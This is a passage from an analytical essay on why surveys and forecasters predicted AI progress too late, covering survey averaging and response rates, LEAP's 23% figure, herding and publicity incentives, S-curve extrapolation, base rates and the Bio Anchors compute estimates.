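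| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% | 16% |
| 40 | 94% | 50% | 13% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 82% | 29% | 71% | 82% |
| 200 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% | 97% |

The mean and median give nearly the same headline date, reaching 50% after 36 and 40 years, but they differ more at the ends of the forecast. The mean reaches 20% after 8 years and 80% after 173, compared with 13 and 93 years for the median. Ana's forecast accounts for most of the early probability in the mean, and Carla's for most of the late doubt. If Carla changes her date from 200 years to 2,000, the median doesn't change, but the mean reaches 50% after 44 years and 80% after about 1,470.

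The same thing happens with the real answers. The table compares Adamczewski's rerun of the organisers' method on the 2023 data with his own preferred analysis. His rerun puts FAOL slightly earlier than the published date of 2116.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

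The year 2843 comes from respondents like Carla. His analysis gives a 50% date 26 years later than the one most people quote from the same survey. Almost all of that difference comes from including FAOL, because his 50% dates for each question on its own are very similar to the organisers'. Taking medians mainly brings the 20% and 80% dates closer together. He is moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement.

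Either average can hide how much people disagree. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a combined forecast in between is close to hardly anyone's answer. On the two questions together, the middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. The charts in the original papers show a narrow band around the average, which readers can easily mistake for agreement. The band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, and it narrows as more people reply, whether or not they agree.

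Some answers were mistakes. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance of an event happening within 20 years than within ten. The organisers removed those answers and corrected entries from people who had typed a calendar year instead of a number of years.

### Who replied, and how old the answers were

About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, as did 10% of those invited in 2024. Katja Grace argues in her *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, that such rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it would predict a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate.

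A low response rate causes bias only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The survey's organisers tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few of them can have quit because the questions annoyed them.

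The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, but they were around a tenth of those invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their lower response rate biases the survey slightly towards later dates. If half of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, and that eight-point shortfall would make the average date a little under a year later.

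This is reasonable evidence against a large bias, but it comes from the person who runs the survey, and most of her reply is about the extinction-risk answers, not the dates. Comparing backgrounds also can't show whether busy or sceptical researchers in every group chose not to take part.

The effect of having few forecasters from leading AI companies is harder to assess. The expert panel LEAP allows a partial check, since 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when it began. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on each suitable question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. Working in the industry therefore doesn't seem to change forecasts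 much. But 20 people are too few to show what staff with access to unreleased models believe, and the comparisons grouped them with the other 56 industry experts.

Survey results can also be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts published the 2024 answers in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. In the 14 months before that round, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance had moved five years closer, to 2042. At the same rate, it would have reached 2034 or 2035 by publication. Nobody knows whether it did, but anyone who took 2042 as the field's current view was relying on opinions from before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

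### What LEAP's 23% meant

A summary can also change the meaning of a survey result. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported LEAP's 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as a probability. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) sets out several objections from a reader. The survey asked panellists to choose the best match among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. A world can match the rapid scenario best without containing everything in it, so the 23% figure for that scenario was not the probability that the events it described would happen. The institute quickly accepted this point, according to a comment by the same reader under titotal's post on the error.

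The other main objection was that the 23% was a forecast of how the panel would vote in December 2030. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning. Three panellists could all answer 23% while holding very different views:

| What the panellist believes | Expected vote for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 23% of the panel will certainly choose it | 23% | 0% |
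| A 23% chance that everyone will choose it, otherwise nobody | 23% | 23% |
| A 50% chance that 46% will choose it and the rest split evenly, otherwise nobody | 23% | 50% |

The institute at first defended its use of the word "probability". It argued that when a question has no clear answer, a later verdict by the panel can stand in for the truth, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. It then corrected both the report and the public summary.

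The correction makes the wording accurate but doesn't recover the missing probabilities. If many panellists misread the question, as titotal believes, the average mixes predicted votes with personal probabilities, and nobody can separate them. The institute had also used the 23% to show that experts expect less than the heads of AI companies do, but other forecasts also show this. The median expert forecast 2% growth in white-collar jobs by 2030, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of unemployment reaching 10 to 20% within one to five years. In the spring 2026 wave, the institute asked panellists for timelines for a rapid scenario.

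### Which of these faults make forecasts late

Asking for probabilities at fixed years is the clearest fault that pushes dates in one direction, in this case later, and it affects forecasts that have since been tested. In 2023 the combined forecast put an AI solution to a famous open mathematics problem 27 years away, and AI produced one in three years. For HLMI, the respondents who named years gave a wait of 17 years, compared with 24 for both versions of the question combined. If the same ratio held for the mathematics question, dropping the fixed-years version would have cut the forecast from 27 years to about 19, which is still about 16 years too long.

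The low response rate among researchers educated in Asia also makes the forecast dates later, but probably by less than a year. The absence of company researchers may do the same, by an unknown amount. The FAOL wording produces much later dates than the HLMI wording, but neither milestone has resolved, and the FAOL wording wasn't used in the forecasts for individual tasks. Slow publication means readers see outdated forecasts, but it doesn't make the original forecasts less accurate.

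Averaging probabilities has the opposite effect, because a few people with early dates raise the average chance of early arrival, so a median would have made the researchers look more surprised by fast progress. Poorly fitting curves and mistyped answers add noise, which mostly cancels out in a large sample. The dispute over the 23% concerns a vote in 2030 and does not affect any forecast scored so far.

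Survey methods therefore explain only part of why the survey forecasts were too late. Forecasters in the 2021 and 2022 tournaments answered different questions, gave full ranges and knew they would be scored, but most of their forecasts for language-model benchmarks were still too low.

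## Why whole groups of forecasters err in the same direction

Averaging removes the errors that forecasters make separately but not the ones they share. Forecasters as a group expected AI to reach certain test scores later than it did, so the explanation must apply to many people at once. Some proposed explanations concern what forecasters gain by agreeing or disagreeing with each other, and others concern how people reason about growth and unusual events. Most of the evidence comes from finance and economics, and researchers have tested few of these ideas on people who forecast AI.

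### Safety in numbers

Being wrong does less damage to a forecaster's reputation when everyone else was wrong too, because the forecaster can say that nobody could have known. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their reputations may therefore copy each other and ignore what they privately know. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes this motive as sharing the blame.

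Suppose two forecasters, Dana and Leo, must say whether AI will pass some test this year, and the odds look even beforehand. Each has a 50% chance of being able, and neither they nor their clients know who is. Able forecasters all see the same clue, which is right 80% of the time. The others see clues no better than coin tosses. Dana announces her forecast first. Once the result is known, the clients work out how likely Leo is to be able, assuming both forecasts were honest.

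| Result | Chance that Leo is able |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65% |
| Leo right, Dana wrong | 53% |
| Both wrong | 46% |
| Leo wrong, Dana right | 13% |

A mistake hurts Leo's reputation much less if Dana makes it too, because able people see the same clue and so make the same mistakes. Suppose Leo's clue contradicts Dana's forecast. The two clues cancel out, so he thinks both outcomes are equally likely. If he reports his clue, he will be right alone or wrong alone, and his clients will, on average, put the chance that he is able at 33%. If he copies Dana, the average is 56%. Clients who realise that he would copy her whatever his clue was learn nothing from his agreement and stay at 50%, which is still better for him than 33%.

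Because Leo copies Dana's forecast, no one else learns of his clue. Two honest forecasts that agree would be right 74% of the time, but Dana's forecast and Leo's copy are right only 65% of the time, the same as Dana's alone.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying usually doesn't require able people to make the same mistakes, contrary to what Scharfstein and Stein thought. Suppose everyone initially sees a 60% chance that AI will fail the test, and Dana predicts failure. Leo's contrary clue cancels hers and leaves the chance of failure at 60%, so he does best by predicting failure too, even if sharing a mistake with others doesn't excuse it. A mild shared expectation can therefore keep contrary evidence out of the published forecasts.

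Copying spreads whatever the early speakers believed, so it can push forecasts in either direction. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who start out too hopeful about a new technology, take each other's investments as good news, and produce a boom that ends in a crash.

Copying others to protect one's reputation should also leave forecasts close together, but forecasts of AI are usually far apart. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have little reputation to protect, because nobody scores their answers. They more plausibly borrow from published forecasts than copy others out of fear. In a 2025 survey of specialists on conscious computers, some participants said that other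 experts' AI timelines had informed their own, and one named the AI Impacts survey.

### Rewards for standing apart

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) describes the opposite incentive. In its model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity from making the year's best forecast. Forecasters who give the same winning number share the publicity.

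Suppose ten economists all believe that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. They care only about publicity, a prize split equally among those whose forecasts are right. If all ten say 2%, each has a 60% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, an expected share of 6%. One who switches to 3% alone has a 20% chance of winning all of it. They will keep switching until six say 2%, two say 1% and two say 3%, when each expects 10% of the prize and their forecasts differ even though their beliefs are the same.

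Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 forecasts of US growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, made forecasts furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies were closest to it. The test is indirect, because independents may also use different methods. Despite these differences, only one of the 38 firms with long records beat the consensus over the whole period.

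Publicity therefore can't explain an error that a whole group shares. In the example, the average is still 2%, and it stays close to the truth as long as high and low results are about equally likely. The model fits public figures better, because forecasters make news by giving bold dates for superintelligence, not by agreeing with everyone else. People who hear only the boldest dates will also think forecasters disagree more than they do.

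### What researchers think their colleagues think

Most people in a field may privately doubt an idea while each thinks the others accept it. They keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. The idea can remain the field's apparent consensus for years because nobody finds out how many colleagues share their doubts.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) found such a gap among researchers in natural language processing, the field that works on language models. In May and June 2022, the survey asked 327 active researchers whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve every important practical problem in the field, and what share of their colleagues would agree. On average, respondents guessed 47%, but only 17% agreed, the largest gap in the survey. People who were completely confident in their guesses about colleagues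 did slightly worse than the rest.

The apparent consensus in this case favoured scaling, while the private doubts were that progress would be slower or take a different route. Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would need explicit representations of linguistic structure. People can report their private doubts in an anonymous survey, so misjudging colleagues can't explain why anonymous surveys of AI researchers gave late dates. The doubts may partly explain the late dates. They weren't clearly mistaken, though, because the statement was extreme and later progress also came from newer methods. Todd credits reinforcement learning, extra computing when a model answers, and software for agents, as well as larger training runs.

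A small survey by Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, found the opposite error among AI specialists. They asked 67 people how likely it was that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what their own group's median answer would be. The 18 experts on AI research and policy predicted a median of 32%, but their actual median was 50%. Seven professional forecasters predicted about 30%, but their actual median was 15%. Philosophers and other academics predicted their own medians almost exactly.

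If the AI experts shifted their public estimates halfway toward what they thought their colleagues believed, they would say 41%, and the field would continue to look more cautious than it was. Caviola and Saad suggest that the gap between the experts' own views and those they attributed to colleagues could have come from social pressure against early dates, but also that people may have credited themselves with special insight or that the survey may have attracted believers. The question was about consciousness, so the result may not apply to forecasts of what AI can do.

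### Growth on an S-shaped curve

Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who extend an exponentially growing series by eye usually guess far too low. Benchmark scores, which can't pass 100%, often follow an S-shaped curve instead, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

This kind of curve is easier to follow in odds. A model that solves 2% of problems has odds of 2 to 98, and a rise to 4% roughly doubles them. The same proportional increase in odds takes a model from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to about 18.5%, rather than the 12% that adding two percentage points would give. The table shows a benchmark on which the odds double every six months, alongside a straight-line forecast from the first two scores.

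| Year | Odds of solving a problem | Score | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% | |
| 1 | 4 to 49 | 8% | |
| 2 | 16 to 49 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 64 to 49 | 57% | 19% |
| 4 | 256 to 49 | 84% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 49 | 95% | 30% |

The pace never changes in this example, but the straight line is 60 points too low by year 4. Straight lines drawn through later scores are too high. For example, a line through the scores for years 2 and 3 gives 89% in year 4, which is slightly too high, and passes 100% in year 5.

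Forecasters who extrapolate in a straight line should therefore guess too low on benchmarks where scores start low and too high on those where scores start high. The AI Digest survey about 2025 partly fits this pattern. Respondents guessed too low on Cybench and OSWorld, which started low, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started high. But FrontierMath also started low, and they were almost exactly right about it.

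LEAP's forecast that FrontierMath scores would rise from 19% in mid-2025 to 75% at the end of 2030 looks stranger in odds than in percentages. It implies that the odds of a correct answer double about every 18 months, but the actual odds almost tripled in the first six months. Todd says he had corrected his own misreading of such curves by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

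Thinking in odds wouldn't have made every forecast accurate. The superforecasters who expected the best score on MATH to rise from 7% to 13% in a year were already predicting that the odds of a correct answer would double, but those odds rose thirteenfold.

A forecaster who handles exponential growth correctly can also predict progress too late if the growth speeds up. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026, the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. The long-run trend implied that this task length would rise to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24. In February, a new model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66. Cotra then raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

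Averages may also be slow to respond to such news. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual economic forecasters change their forecasts too much when news arrives, while the average forecast changes too little. Both can happen if each piece of news reaches only some people. Suppose a result should raise everyone's forecast by one point. If three out of ten forecasters notice it and each add two points, they overreact, but the average rises by only 0.6 points. If later results also call for higher forecasts, the average stays too low. This could have happened with AI researchers after 2016, but nobody has checked by following the same people through a series of results.

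### When little change is a good guess

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting questions such as whether a leader will lose office or a war will start by a certain date. Most such events don't happen by the deadline, so good forecasters start with a base rate (how often similar events have happened before) and adjust it for the case at hand. This habit could explain why superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than experts on AI benchmarks but better on hydrogen and carbon capture.

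The Millennium Prize question shows how a sensible base rate can mislead. One of the problems was solved in the 25 years before LEAP asked the question. That is a rate of about 4% a year, which implies about a 20% chance of another solution by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecast for a solution by AI, or with its substantial help, was also 20%. The match may be a coincidence, but a forecaster who extended the human record would give the same answer. That record stops being a good guide once AI systems can work on the problems too, because it reflects only how fast people solve them.

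Another base rate would have given a much better forecast for FrontierMath. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. FrontierMath came out in November 2024, so a forecaster using that pattern would have expected very high scores by the end of 2026. Using base rates is reasonable, but forecasters have to choose which past events count as similar, and a whole panel can make the same poor choice.

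No experiment has shown that the habit of assuming little change caused the superforecasters' errors. Experts without superforecaster training also expected progress on the same benchmarks to come later than it did. On LEAP, superforecasters have since changed their views more than experts have, so if they did start with this assumption, they were willing to drop it.

### Bio Anchors

A group can also share an error because its members rely on the same calculation. One of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s was Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020, usually called Bio Anchors. Its central estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was in the early 2050s. The report tracks how much useful computing developers can put into training a model:

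effective computing = spending × computing per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Cotra estimated how fast each part would grow. She then made several guesses, some based on the human brain, about how much effective compute AGI would need, and worked out when the supply would reach each level.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her large error was on algorithms, whose efficiency she expected to improve by about 30% a year. It improved by about 200%, so it tripled each year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243.

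Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for general AI because image recognition was a narrow, well-defined task that many researchers had worked on directly. Later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains. Matching a 2012 model was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had warned in her report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

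The size of the error matters because growth rates compound. Astral Codex Ten reports that physical computing grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, effective computing would increase a millionfold in about nine years if algorithms became 30% more efficient each year, and in about six if their efficiency tripled each year.

Similar inputs caused a similar error in a later model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and predicted that AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reports that effective computing had grown about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the model. Correcting the growth rates alone moves the date to late 2034. The model also underestimated how much AI research the AI systems of 2024 could already automate, and raising that estimate as well moves the date to around 2030.

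Some people dispute that Cotra got the structure right. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part is estimating how much computing power AGI needs, and that she got this seriously wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators of *AI 2027*, praised her model but replaced that estimate with his own and reached much earlier dates. The framework therefore doesn't necessarily produce a late forecast. Nobody can settle how much computing power is required until AGI exists.

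Even the corrected growth rate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025, compared with the usual estimate of threefold. A commenter on the post attributes most of the difference to a few models that used unusually large amounts of computing for what they could do. A forecaster who adopts one of these figures also adopts its error, and so does everyone who relies on that forecaster. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test influential models.

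### Past hype, narrow expertise and money

After the failed predictions of AI's founders, later researchers had reason to distrust early dates. The 2022 survey of language researchers found some of the expected pessimism, with about 30% predicting that funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% predicting this within thirty. But Michael and colleagues point out that people could expect a fall for other reasons, such as a few rich companies taking over the research. Most respondents would also have known of earlier failures only second-hand, since just a fifth said they had published before 2009. A better test would compare the dates given by researchers who lived through an earlier slump with those given by newcomers.

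Specialists may know one part of a problem so well that they misjudge the rest. They seem to overrate the difficulty of automating their own work, as AI researchers did when they named computing and mathematics among the last occupations to be automated. They can also underrate the difficulty of automating other people's work, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiologists. But specialisation can't explain errors that very different specialists share. Economists and machine learning experts gave almost identical wrong forecasts for METR's trial with programmers, and LEAP's professional groups mostly agree.

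Financial incentives should push forecasts toward whatever benefits the forecaster. The heads of AI companies would then predict early dates, and people whose jobs AI threatens might be doubtful, like the recruiters who expected an AI interviewer to do worse than they did. The evidence from economics is mixed. Laster and colleagues cite a study by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasters leaned toward outcomes that would help their employers. In their own data, average forecasts of US growth differed little between forecasters' industries. They caution that this is a weak test, because strong growth helps most firms, while a cheaper currency helps exporters and hurts importers. AI forecasts are more like the currency case, since a company that sells AI gains much more from optimism about AI than a hospital does.

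### Matching causes to errors

The direction of an error helps narrow down its cause. The table compares the direction that each explanation predicts with the evidence from AI forecasters.

| Cause | Predicted error | Evidence from AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying to protect a reputation | Early or late, following the first speakers | Weak, since forecasts differ widely |
| Seeking publicity | Extreme individual dates, little error in the average | Untested |
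| Misjudging colleagues | Early or late | Two surveys found misjudgements, but not their effect on forecasts |
| Averages that absorb news slowly | Late while progress is fast | Untested |
| Straight-line guesses | Late on low scores, early on high ones | Fits several benchmarks |
| Assuming little change | Late when change is fast | Fits the 2022 tournament, but no experiment |
| Sharing a model with wrong inputs | Late if its growth rates are too low | Clear for Bio Anchors, but not for how many people relied on it |
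| Memory of past hype | Late | Untested |
| Narrow expertise | Late on one's own work, early on other people's | A few cases |
| Financial interest | Early for sellers of AI, late for people it threatens | A few cases |

Straight-line guesses and the assumption of little change best explain why forecasters expected AI to reach benchmark scores later than it did. They don't explain why forecasters overestimated how much existing AI tools would help programmers and laboratory beginners, because those forecasts depended little, if at all, on predicting growth.

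A standing panel such as LEAP could test the two leading explanations with little extra effort. It could show past scores as percentages to a random half of its members and as odds to the other half. It could also give some members the record of human mathematicians and others the record of earlier benchmarks. If the groups gave very different forecasts, the way organisers present the past would account for part of the error.
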